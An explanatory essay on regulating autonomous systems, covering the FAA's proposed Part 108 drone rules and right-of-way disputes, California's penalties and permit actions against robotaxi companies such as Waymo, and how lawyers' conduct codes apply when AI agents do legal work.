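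A company that wants to fly farther needs a waiver and must explain how it will detect and avoid other aircraft. The FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight by December 2025, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Most approved operators rely on other aircraft's ADS-B broadcasts, though the FAA has also accepted cameras, microphones and ground radar.

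Waivers let the agency look at each place separately, so it can treat a pipeline in the desert differently from a suburb with a hospital helipad. But this takes time, and AUVSI, the drone industry's trade group, complains in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" has kept companies from growing.

In May 2024, Congress gave the FAA four months to propose a general rule and 16 months after publishing the proposal to finish it. The proposal appeared on 7 August 2025, nearly eleven months late. An executive order had set a deadline of 1 February 2026 for the final rule, and the agency missed that too. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was still there on 3 December, four days before the deadline set by Congress. The final rule's terms may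 differ from the proposal's.

The proposed rules would allow drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds with their load, about as much as a loaded two-seat light aeroplane, to fly up to 400 feet above the ground, according to Roberson, Inman and Yepez (2025), in *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*. The heaviest drones would mostly spray crops, and delivery drones flying under a permit could weigh at most 55 pounds. No drone could carry passengers. The rules would also limit speed to 87 knots and require operators to register launch and landing sites in advance and control access to them, according to FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*.

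### The company instead of the pilot

Under Part 107, the remote pilot is directly responsible for the flight and can lose their pilot certificate for flying badly. Part 108 would put the operating company in that position instead. The company would need a permit for lower-risk work, such as most package delivery, and a certificate for heavier or faster drones and larger fleets. The certificate would involve a closer FAA review, a training programme and a formal system for finding and managing safety risks.

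The company would appoint an operations supervisor, who is responsible for following the rules and making sure the staff are ready, and flight coordinators, who oversee the flights. Neither would need a pilot certificate from the FAA, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. A flight coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience with the model of drone, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, and could monitor several drones at once. The coordinator's controls would be limited, because the software is supposed to keep the drone stable and on course without help.

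This arrangement fits the way such drones fly. If one coordinator monitors 20 drones and checks each for three seconds, they return to each drone once a minute, but an aircraft detected a kilometre away may arrive in about 11 seconds. The coordinator would probably not see the danger in time to act, so it would be unreasonable to hold them responsible for that encounter. The company chose the sensors, the software and the number of drones per person, so only the company can correct a bad choice.

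On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona hit the same crane within minutes of each other, and debris fell into two parking lots. Nobody was hurt. In its comments on the proposal, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, the largest pilots' group, declines to guess at the cause but thinks two crashes into one obstacle suggest a systemic problem (AOPA 2025). If so, suspending one person's certificate would have achieved little, whereas a regulator that can stop the whole fleet could have prevented a third crash.

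However, the FAA could hold the company responsible for a flight and still require its staff to be licensed. In a joint statement, AOPA and nine other organisations, representing helicopter operators, crop-dusting pilots, balloonists, parachutists and others, asked the FAA to license the new staff or at least set a common training standard. One of them, Pilot Institute, sells pilot training and would probably gain from such a requirement, though the request is still sensible. Five hours may be enough to learn a control screen, but probably not to learn where crop dusters fly in June or why a medical helicopter might land on a road. The FAA could require a written test on such things.

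### When a drone would have right of way

The existing rules for crewed aircraft largely give right of way to the aircraft that is less able to manoeuvre. A balloon, which can't steer, has right of way over every other kind of aircraft. A glider has right of way over an aeroplane, because the aeroplane can use its engine to climb out of the way. Under Part 107, small drones must give way to all other aircraft.

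Part 108 would replace this order with a presumption that the drone has right of way. According to the notice that the FAA published in January 2026, the presumption has four exceptions. The drone would have to yield if the crewed aircraft:

- is broadcasting its position by ADS-B Out or an approved alternative device;
- is in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports;
- is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport; or
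- is over a "Category 5" area, the most densely populated kind.

Category 5 covers places within half a mile of a population-map cell containing at least 2,500 people, so it mostly applies to the centres of large cities.

Elsewhere, pilots would keep their right of way only if they carried a working transmitter. This would give them a reason to buy one and give drone companies a cheap way to detect their aircraft. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but didn't propose it because of the cost.

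The requirement to detect aircraft that don't broadcast covers only Class B and C airspace and Category 5 areas. Outside those areas, a drone would have to yield to an old aeroplane without a transmitter landing at a small country airport, but it wouldn't need any equipment that could detect the aeroplane. According to an analysis by the Experimental Aircraft Association, quoted by General Aviation News (2025), drones would also have to avoid airports. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because an aeroplane begins its approach some distance from the runway.

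### A crop duster and a delivery drone

A crop duster with no transmitter might be spraying a field at 100 feet, many miles from any city or airport, when a delivery drone approaches at the same height on its way to a farmhouse.

The aeroplane isn't broadcasting, the field isn't in Class B or C airspace, the pilot isn't taking off or landing, and hardly anyone lives nearby. None of the exceptions applies, so the drone has right of way and the pilot must keep clear. Small changes to the encounter can change who has right of way.

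| What changes | Who must give way |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The aeroplane |
| The aeroplane broadcasts its position | The drone |
| The transmitter fails during the flight | The aeroplane |
| The field is in Class C airspace | The drone |
| The aeroplane is landing at a public airport | The drone |
| The aeroplane is landing on a farm track | Unclear |
| The drone is in a "shielded area" beside a power line | The aeroplane, even if it broadcasts |

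A shielded area is a zone close to infrastructure, where the FAA does not expect crewed aircraft. Drones there would not have to yield even to aircraft that broadcast their position, according to a summary by the National Agricultural Aviation Association (NAAA), which represents crop-dusting pilots. These pilots do fly in such areas because power lines often run through fields, and the ten organisations say that crewed aircraft regularly work within 50 feet of infrastructure.

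A pilot whose transmitter fails loses right of way and may not know it. It is unclear whether a pilot landing on a farm track has right of way because, as AOPA complains, the proposal doesn't specify which landing places count as airports or when an arrival begins.

Even a pilot who knows the rule may be unable to follow it. Suppose the aeroplane is flying at 120 knots towards an oncoming drone that is flying at 60 knots and has a frontal area of 5 square feet. By the visual search formula of Underhill and colleagues, the pilot has about a 3% chance of seeing the drone in time, compared with 48% for a Cessna 172 under the same conditions. A 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study cited by AOPA also put the chance of detecting a small drone well below 10%.

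Part 108 would require drones to carry anti-collision lights, which should help. But pilots could depend on a light only if it made the drone much easier to see, and a crop-dusting pilot is also watching for wires and trees.

The drone in this example may have no camera or radar that could detect the aeroplane. The law would then require the pilot to avoid a drone that the pilot probably can't see. This defect is more serious than the complexity of the exceptions, because better maps or training would not correct it.

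### The objections from pilots

The FAA received about 3,100 comments on Part 108, and more than half discussed right of way. Many commenters thought rules that vary from place to place would confuse people, and many doubted that crewed aircraft could yield to drones in practice.

AOPA wants to keep the right-of-way order based on manoeuvrability. Many drones can stop and hover, or turn far more sharply than an aeroplane, so they can usually get out of the way more easily. The proposal would reverse this order for a balloon without a transmitter, which would have to give way to the drone even though its pilot can only climb or descend. In the simulations by Callari and colleagues, a drone that could detect balloons avoided nearly all of them. The association for hang-glider and paraglider pilots made a similar complaint to the FAA in 2022, saying that drones are hard to see and are faster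 and more agile than hang-gliders and paragliders.

AOPA also objects that a drone with nobody on board could have right of way over an aircraft with people in it. In a collision, the pilot might die while the company might lose a drone, but this alone doesn't determine who should move. If the pilot could see the drone easily and the drone couldn't change course, having the pilot move would be safer for both. AOPA accepts something like this for a drone hovering beside a structure to inspect it, provided that the drone is highly visible.

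The population areas may be the hardest part of the rules to apply in flight. AOPA asks how pilots are supposed to know which category they are over, because the boundaries don't follow anything visible from the air. At 120 knots, an aeroplane crosses half a mile in about 13 seconds, so a pilot near a city centre could lose right of way and regain it within a minute.

Supporters of the proposal assume that, away from airports, few crewed aircraft fly as low as the drones would. AOPA calls this the "big sky" theory and lists crop dusters, seaplanes, police aircraft and pipeline inspectors as counterexamples. The National Transportation Safety Board told GAO in September 2025 that five of the 37 US drone incidents it had investigated since 2006 were mid-air collisions with crewed aircraft. This record doesn't settle whether the assumption is right, because during most of those years nearly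 all drones had to stay within sight of their pilots. The FAA expected the number of commercial drones to pass one million by the end of 2025.

In 2022, an advisory committee made a similar proposal, recommending that low-flying crewed aircraft without transmitters yield to drones. The FAA told GAO that this failed to account for the limitations of such aircraft, and for police and military flights that turn off their transmitters for security. The FAA's own proposal adds exceptions, which protect a police helicopter over a city centre but not one searching farmland for a suspect with its transmitter off.

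### What the drone companies want

AUVSI welcomed the proposal as "a watershed moment" for the industry, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUVSI Issues Initial Analysis of FAA's Part 108 BVLOS NPRM*. Companies that already fly drones were more cautious, and some told Aerospace America they worried about how they would be expected to avoid other aircraft and what equipment they would have to use.

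Drone companies told GAO that receiving ADS-B is their most effective way to detect aircraft, because it can reveal an aircraft several miles away, along with its speed and direction. Cameras can confuse aircraft with birds, microphones pick up wind and traffic, and ground radar limits the drone to one area. One company argued that extra sensors would also make a drone heavier and so more dangerous in a collision. That is a reasonable concern about heavy equipment on a small drone, but it doesn't justify leaving the drone unable to detect the aircraft at all, since a slightly heavier drone that avoids most collisions would be safer overall.

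Pilots' groups told GAO that the safest solution for now is for drones to both receive ADS-B broadcasts and use a sensor, on board or elsewhere, to detect aircraft that don't broadcast. The sensor would also still work if someone jammed the satellite signals that ADS-B depends on. AOPA wants the combination required in all airspace. The FAA has approved some waivers on this basis, including one for a company whose drones detect aircraft with microphones and automatically turn away from them, so the combination is feasible in at least some places.

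Manufacturers and industry groups did not all agree either. Participants at two FAA listening sessions in January 2026 generally supported broadcasting devices, but some wanted detect and avoid to be mandatory, and others warned the agency against tying the rule to one technology.

### A transmitter nobody sells

The proposal depends on a cheap portable transmitter for aircraft that can't use ordinary ADS-B Out. AOPA estimates that at least 17,000 American aircraft have no electrical system to power ordinary ADS-B Out equipment. The FAA has written a standard for a simpler device, the Traffic Awareness Beacon System, but GAO reports that no manufacturer has produced it, partly because of development costs.

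Portable transmitters also have technical problems. In FAA tests in 2024, signal strength depended on where in the cockpit the device was, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built. These losses multiply, so if each of the three halved the power, only an eighth would be left. Because radio power falls with the square of distance, a drone that could otherwise receive the signal from 5 nautical miles would then receive it from about 1.8. At a closing speed of 180 knots, the drone would still have about 35 seconds' warning, roughly three times what it would get from a sensor that detects aircraft at a kilometre. Even a badly placed transmitter could therefore help a great deal, as long as the drone can receive its signal.

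That isn't guaranteed. AOPA points out that the proposed devices would send signals only to other aircraft, not to ground stations, and that the proposal doesn't explicitly require drones to carry a receiver. A company that gets traffic data from ground stations could therefore miss aircraft whose owners bought transmitters to be seen. Requiring a receiver on every drone would be a simple fix.

In January 2026, the FAA reopened the comment period for 14 days. It asked seven questions, all about devices that make crewed aircraft detectable, including which ones exist, how soon others could be on sale and whether they could keep a pilot anonymous. It did not ask whether crewed aircraft should have to yield at all. Anonymity matters because some pilots fear that the authorities will use the broadcasts to track them or enforce noise rules. Federal law already bars the FAA from opening a non-criminal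 investigation based on ADS-B data alone, but the agency can use the data once a complaint has started one.

The FAA wants all aircraft eventually to share their positions electronically, through a system that should begin working around 2035. ADS-B can't do this for drones because so many of them could overload its radio frequencies, so the FAA expects industry to develop a new technology for two-way communication. Pilots who buy a transmitter to keep their right of way may therefore have to replace it within a decade. GAO found that the FAA had not set technical milestones for the new system or said who would do what, and recommended in February 2026 that it do both. The Department of Transportation agreed.

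### Who should pay to adapt?

Most of the dispute is about whether drone companies or existing users should bear the cost of sharing the air. AOPA says drone companies should, because they are the new arrivals and because of the kind of flights they want to make and the effect on others. It adds that owners of crewed aircraft have already paid for many rounds of compulsory equipment, and that they pay taxes and fees into the federal aviation trust fund, while drone operators have not had to contribute to it. Some other commenters answered that compulsory transmitters on all low-flying aircraft are the only workable protection.

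Crewed aircraft were there first, which is a fair reason not to impose sudden costs on their owners, but it doesn't show which solution is cheapest. Suppose a portable transmitter costs $500 and sensors able to detect silent aircraft cost $3,000 per drone. Equipping the 17,000 aircraft without electrical systems would cost $8.5 million, while the sensors would cost $3 million for a national fleet of 1,000 drones and $30 million for 10,000. The two options cost the same at about 2,800 drones, so the argument for transmitters becomes stronger as the industry grows. Many other aircraft also lack transmitters, and equipping them too would raise the break-even point.

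Drone companies could pay to put the cheaper equipment on crewed aircraft. With 10,000 drones, a one-time fee of $850 each would cover the $8.5 million. AOPA asks for a subsidy or rebate like the one the FAA offered when it made ADS-B Out compulsory in much of the country's airspace in 2020. Having the companies pay would answer much of the complaint about fairness, but not the one about safety, because some transmitters will fail and some pilots will not carry them. The FAA's proposal saves the companies the cost of sensors and leaves the remaining risk with pilots without a working transmitter.

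The European Union divides the burden differently. Under its U-space rules, which have applied since January 2023, national authorities designate zones for drone traffic. Drone operators in a zone must use a certified service that approves each flight and tells them about other traffic, and they must act on that information to avoid collisions. Crewed aircraft that enter without being under air traffic control must continuously broadcast their position using ADS-B, a cheaper low-power device or the mobile phone network. Where controllers are in charge, they can temporarily close part of the zone to drones to let a crewed aircraft through.

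A European glider pilot may therefore have to buy a transmitter too, or stay out of the zone. But the pilot can find the zone's boundary on a chart before taking off, and a lost signal doesn't give a drone right of way over the glider. The traffic services companies are testing with the FAA in North Texas coordinate drones only with one another, and according to the Experimental Aircraft Association's analysis, they don't yet work with air traffic control technology. The European approach is easier for pilots to follow, though it can leave drone companies waiting for a government to designate a zone.

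The ten American organisations propose a phased approach, in which drones would rely on transmitters to avoid traffic only once the transmitters had been tested and were widely available. The FAA could adopt the permits, staff roles and company's responsibility at once and leave the right-of-way rule unchanged until then. The industry could keep growing, because drone companies with waivers already fly out of sight while generally yielding to everyone else.

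## How violations by driverless cars are punished and corrected

A human driver who runs a red light in California pays about $500 and gets a point on their licence, which they can lose if they get four points within a year. The penalty should make that driver more careful, but it doesn't change how anyone else drives. When a robotaxi runs the same light, the penalty has to apply to the company behind it, and every other car with the same software probably has the same fault.

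### Why a fine works differently on a fleet

A person who gets a ticket can start driving better the next day at no cost, but a company has to pay engineers to find the cause, change the software and test the result. If this costs $500,000 and the fine for each violation is $115, the change pays for itself only after preventing about 4,350 fines. A company with 5,000 cars would reach that number much sooner than one with 50, which might just keep paying the fines. Small fines should therefore give companies with large fleets more reason to fix their software, if the police notice enough of the violations.

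Once the company does update the software, the change can reach every car within days, whereas fining one human driver doesn't correct all the others. But a bad update can spread just as quickly.

Penalty points are harder to adapt. Suppose 1,200 robotaxis each drive 150 miles a day, and a typical person drives 12,000 miles a year. The fleet would drive as far in one day as a person does in 15 years. If careful people get one ticket every ten years, a fleet that drove as well as they do would get three tickets every two days. It would reach four points and lose its licence within three days. Any threshold for a fleet therefore has to be a rate, such as violations per million miles.

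### From a ticket to a suspension

California has several ways to respond when a driverless car breaks a rule. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Tool | Who uses it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Parking ticket | City | Pay a fine |
| Notice of noncompliance | Police officer | Forward it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) |
| Information request | DMV | Explain the incident and list similar ones |
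| Recall | Manufacturer, sometimes under pressure from the federal regulator | Correct the defect in every affected car |
| Permit restriction | DMV | Avoid certain roads or hours, run fewer cars, or put a test driver on board |
| Suspension or revocation | DMV | Stop the driverless service |

When a company recalls its robotaxis, it reports a safety defect to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. It can usually correct the defect with a software update, without bringing the cars back to a garage, as Tesla did when its cars were rolling through stop signs. NHTSA doesn't have to approve the update first, so the cars can keep driving before it's clear whether the update works.

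A company whose permit is restricted has to satisfy the regulator before its cars return to the road. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department must normally give 30 days' notice before it suspends or revokes a permit, but it can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard" or if the company misrepresented safety information. The company can ask for a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The department lifts a restriction once the company submits data showing it has dealt with the problem.

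Suspending a company's permits is the most severe of these tools and can end its business. In October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, according to a California State Assembly analysis. One of the company's robotaxis had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the DMV accused Cruise of misrepresenting its cars' safety. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi service in 2024.

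### What an officer can issue under AB 1777

Since 1 July 2026, a California law called AB 1777 has let police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when they see a moving violation by a car with no human driver. The notice must give the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the number plate, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025).

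Suppose an officer pulls over a robotaxi that failed to yield to a pedestrian. According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer can tell the company's remote operator that a noncompliance notice is coming, and then leaves it in the car with the registration and insurance papers. The company has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer thought the driving was dangerous and marked the notice for priority review.

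After a traffic stop, the DMV relies on the company to report its own violation. A company that hides a notice risks its permit, which is worth far more than the notice could cost it, but only if the DMV finds out about the notice. Police departments could send the DMV a monthly list of notices with little work. The rules already require a copy to go to the DMV when an officer issues a notice without stopping the car.

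AB 1777 doesn't attach a fine to these notices, though news reports often call them tickets. It also states that a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest it. *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (Asperin, 2026) explains that the law sets no specific financial or criminal penalty even for repeated notices and leaves their effect on permits to the DMV.

This is a milder punishment than a human driver would face for the same violation, but it could be a more effective way to correct a fleet. A traffic court would consider only whether one driver failed to yield on one day. The DMV may ask for sensor data, camera footage and the car's braking and steering commands. It may also ask about the software version, every similar incident and what the company has done to prevent another.

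The weakness is that the DMV may ask for all this but doesn't have to, and no number or rate of notices automatically leads to a restriction. The DMV could calculate a rate, because companies must already report their mileage every quarter. If it published each company's notices per million miles, the public could see whether a fleet was improving.

### When a car blocks an ambulance

AB 1777 gives a company two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area after emergency officials order driverless cars out, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. Such an order can clear only cars that are still able to move.

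In August 2025, a driverless car got stuck near a grass fire outside Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it. That December, a power cut in San Francisco reportedly stalled about 1,500 Waymo cars, and responders who tried to reach robotaxi companies waited up to 53 minutes. Senator Dave Cortese's office cites both incidents as reasons for a further law in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. According to Cal Cities' *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026), companies had no duty to send anyone to help, so local crews could be left with the job.

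Governor Gavin Newsom signed that law, SB 1246, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2028. San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) summarises it in *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Companies must let emergency officials shut down or move a car remotely, send a local technician on request, and warn cities when an outage affects their cars. If a car blocks emergency vehicles for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician, the company can be fined up to $10,000. Other violations carry fines of up to $5,000.

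The $10,000 fine applies to each car, which makes sense for fleets because their cars can fail together. If 100 of the cars in the San Francisco power cut had blocked crews for that long, the fines could have reached $1 million. Fines that large would give a company a reason to prepare for a citywide failure as well as the occasional breakdown.

A company whose technicians always cleared the road in 29 minutes would never pay the $10,000 fine, but that is a long time for someone waiting for an ambulance. Moving the car remotely should therefore help more than the fine does, if that works during a power cut or a mobile network failure.

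Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), a comment on the bill's April 2026 version, objected that the bill adds rigid requirements instead of setting performance standards. A performance standard could require companies to clear a blocked road within ten minutes and let them choose between a technician, a tow truck and remote driving. That would be better than requiring a technician, who may be slower. But firefighters also need a procedure that works for every company's cars, since they can't look up a different one at each fire. The law's requirement that remote drivers live in the United States is harder to justify this way.

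### Waymo's parking tickets in San Francisco

Cities can fine driverless cars for parking violations without AB 1777, because a parking ticket goes to the vehicle's owner and nobody has to identify a driver. Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, costing $957,008, according to city data obtained by the news site Gazetteer SF. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, counts 4,178 of these tickets in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026, compared with 589 in all of 2024. Waymo told Gazetteer that it pays the tickets through a city programme for fleets and is working to improve its parking.

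The average fine was about $115. Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). The fines in 2026 came to about $2 per car per day across 1,200 cars. If each car made 20 trips a day, that would be 10 cents a trip, which Waymo could add to the fare without passengers noticing.

Three places account for about 15% of the tickets. Waymo's cars got 577 at 85 North Point Street, near the Pier 39 tourist attractions, 369 at an address two blocks away and 288 on Drumm Street in the financial district. A person who got a $115 ticket at one address would probably avoid stopping there again. Waymo could presumably have kept its cars away from 85 North Point Street with a small change to its map. The fines did not work well there, unless most of the 577 tickets came in a short period before such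 a change.

Herger, who writes a pro-robotaxi blog, blames the rules more than the cars. A taxi in San Francisco must stop within 12 inches of the kerb and keep clear of bus stops, hydrants, driveways and bicycle lanes. Parked private cars take up most of the remaining space, so a robotaxi may have to stop illegally or drop its passenger some distance from the destination.

This argument works well for some of the tickets. The most common violation, with 2,038 tickets, was stopping in a space reserved for particular vehicles such as tour buses. If many passengers want to get out near Pier 39, the city could turn part of the kerb into a loading zone for everyone. The argument is weaker for bicycle lanes, where a stopped car forces cyclists into traffic whether or not it has a driver. The argument applies equally to human taxi drivers, so it supports changing the kerb rules for everyone instead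 of exempting robotaxis.

The tickets don't show whether Waymo parks worse than people do. The number rose sevenfold between 2024 and 2025, but Waymo's service was also growing. If 1,200 cars each made 20 trips a day, the 2026 total would be about one ticket per 1,150 trips, but there is no comparable figure for Uber drivers. A human driver may also be less likely to get a ticket for the same illegal stop, because they can pull away or ask for another minute when they see an officer coming, while a robotaxi may just wait for its passenger. A fairer comparison would count illegal stops per pick-up for both at the same kerb, whether or not they were ticketed.

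### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. In Austin, where school buses carry cameras, the school district counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars between August and late November, including one while a child was still in the road.

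Five of the passes came in November, after Waymo told the district it had updated its software to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools while children were arriving and leaving, but Waymo declined. In December, Waymo filed a recall of just over 3,000 cars, which had already received a newer update. Austin's buses kept recording violations, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, opened its own investigation.

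According to the board's preliminary findings, in one of the January incidents the car sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on, the worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. A software update alone can't prevent that mistake. The company also has to train its staff or make the car wait when its own cameras detect flashing lights.

The rule fits driverless cars well. It protects children who may step out from behind a bus, hidden from both drivers and sensors. It is also precise, so applying it requires no judgment about what is reasonable. The system around the car failed, and lawmakers have no reason to write a different rule for driverless cars.

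An Austin school police official told reporters that 98% of people who get one ticket for passing a bus don't get another, and contrasted this with Waymo, whose cars kept passing buses illegally. The comparison is weaker evidence against Waymo than it sounds. If every driver had a 2% chance of getting such a ticket in a given year, 98% of those ticketed would avoid a second one over the next year even if the first hadn't changed their driving. The official also counted Waymo's whole fleet as a single driver, although it meets far more buses than any one person does.

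A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it encountered. The bus cameras record the violations, but someone would also have to count the drivers who stopped. Even without that count, the violations after the November update show that Waymo announced a solution too early.

### Off the freeway

Waymo paused freeway rides after its cars drove into active construction zones in May 2026. In June, it filed a recall that covered nearly 4,000 cars and described more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* and eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Waymo resumed freeway service later that year.

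On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers slow all the traffic behind them, usually to make the road ahead safe. A video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Its spokesperson said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that the department found an imminent hazard because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones with workers in them, despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both the permit to carry passengers and the permit for driverless testing.

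Waymo's nationwide pause affected all five areas with freeway rides, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although California's order has no force in other states. Aguilar Prieto reports that the company has 13 operating areas (*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026), so the pause did not affect most of them. The wider pause makes sense if the cars use much the same software everywhere, because a car that misreads a closure in California could do the same in Texas.

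Waymo called the events "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that nobody was hurt on Route 101. However, three cars entered the same closure, which suggests a shared fault, and the company had already recalled its fleet for the same kind of mistake. Waymo also says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that is true, it might not answer the DMV, because roadworks make up a small part of all driving and the overall crash rate might not reveal a danger that falls mainly on road workers.

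As with the school buses, the rule is sound and the cars failed to follow it. A human driver who ignored cones or a patrol car would deserve a ticket too. Crews can close a lane within minutes, so a car can't rely on a map alone. It has to recognise the closure from whatever the crew has put out, whether cones, signs or a parked truck. Road agencies could help by broadcasting closures electronically, but a car that relied on the broadcasts would miss any closure a crew forgot to send out.

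Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The software update in Waymo's latest recall doesn't end the ban by itself. As of mid-November, the DMV had given no date for a decision.

It also hasn't published a number for "reliably". To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a mistake. Waymo can collect some of these safely, because it still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The DMV would have to count it as a failure whenever a specialist took over to keep the car out of a closure.

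## Professional conduct codes when an AI agent does the work

Lawyers, doctors and other professionals work under conduct codes as well as ordinary law. The best-known American code for lawyers is the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary association of lawyers, first adopted in 1983. The Model Rules bind lawyers only in states that adopt a version of them, usually through the state's highest court, which can then suspend or disbar a lawyer who breaks them. Software has no licence that a court could take away, so it matters a lot whether a licensed person checks its work before the client relies on it.

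### A lawyer who uses AI

In July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee published Formal Opinion 512, which applies the existing rules to lawyers who use generative AI and places no duties on the software. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and must verify its output as thoroughly as the task requires. Before entering a client's information into a tool that learns from what users type, they need the client's informed consent, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for the hours worked, even if the task would have taken longer by hand.

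The opinion is advisory, but courts have started to write similar duties into their own rules. In New York, Part 161 of the court rules requires all lawyers and parties, including people who represent themselves, to carefully review any filing that AI helped to write and make sure it contains no invented cases or statutes. Their signature certifies that they did so, and a judge may punish them if they did not.

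Opinion 512 and Part 161 both keep the rule written for humans and apply it to the person who signs. This works as long as that person has the time and knowledge to check what the software wrote.

### Competence, confidentiality, candour and supervision

Model Rule 1.1 requires the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that a case reasonably needs. Examiners can test software for much of this. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 413 legal research questions, giving them tools to search the web and case law. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% fully correctly. An answer failed if it missed a single required point or if its sources failed verification. Under such grading, a model that met each of six independent requirements 87% of the time would pass only 43% of the time. This strictness suits legal research, because relying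 on one overruled case can lose a motion. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the best score today is probably higher.

Confidentiality under Rule 1.6 is partly an engineering problem. A developer can separate each client's files, delete them on schedule and keep them out of training data. But the client also needs assurance that the company running the software will take these steps, so the duty has to bind the company. The rule's exceptions require judgment. A lawyer may, but need not, reveal a client's secret to prevent a reasonably certain death. For an AI agent, someone would have to decide in advance when it should reveal a secret and whom it should tell.

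Rule 3.3, on candour to the court, bars lawyers from knowingly making false statements to a judge and requires them to point out binding decisions that directly hurt their own client if the other side has missed them. Software can check that a case exists and search for unfavourable ones. Replacing the lawyer is harder when a client lies on the witness stand. The lawyer must try to get the client to correct the lie and, if that fails, may have to tell the judge. The judge has some reason to believe the lawyer, because the lawyer could be disbarred for making it up. A message from the client's software would give the judge no such reason unless a company had vouched for it and would face a penalty for a false report.

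Supervision almost by definition needs a person. Under Rule 5.3, lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the nonlawyers who help them act in line with the lawyers' own duties, and Opinion 512 extends this to AI tools. If an agent drafts 200 contracts a day and a lawyer needs 15 minutes to check each one, checking a day's contracts would take 50 hours. If the lawyer instead checks 20 at random, and two of the 200 contain a serious mistake, the sample has only a 19% chance of including at least one of those two.

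The lawyer is then in much the same position as a coordinator watching 20 delivery drones, and the firm that set the workload should share the responsibility. English law already regulates firms as well as individuals. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved a law firm based on AI, which has since won in court, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026). The software is still not a solicitor, but every firm the regulator authorises must have compliance officers, so there is still someone to discipline.

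### The same model on both sides

Suppose a landlord refuses to return a tenant's $2,000 deposit, and both of them ask the same chatbot for advice. A human lawyer could not advise both, because Rule 1.7 treats this as a conflict of interest. If the dispute goes to court, the clients cannot waive the conflict. Two lawyers at the same firm generally couldn't each advise one side either, because Rule 1.10 extends one lawyer's conflict to the others.

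These rules guard against several dangers, and software could avoid two of them better than a person. A lawyer who has heard the tenant's secrets can't forget them while advising the landlord. The copy of the model that advises the landlord normally has no access to the tenant's conversation, unless the company shares memory between accounts or has trained the model on that conversation. A lawyer may also hold back for fear of upsetting the other client, whereas each copy of the model has instructions from only one side.

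Money can still create a conflict of interest. If the landlord is a property company that pays for 10,000 subscriptions, the chatbot's developer has a reason to please it. The developer probably wouldn't change the advice about one deposit, but it might train the model to give advice more favorable to landlords in general, and a tenant would have no way to notice.

A shared model also creates dangers that the human rules were not written to address. The landlord could describe the dispute from the tenant's side and ask the chatbot 100 times what to accept. If it recommends settling for $1,200 in 80 of the answers, the landlord has a good estimate of what the tenant's adviser will say, without any leak. The tenant could do the same, but a company with many such disputes is more likely to bother. Both advisers can also make the same mistake. If the model wrongly states that a landlord has 60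 days to return a deposit when the law allows 30, neither side's adviser will correct the other.

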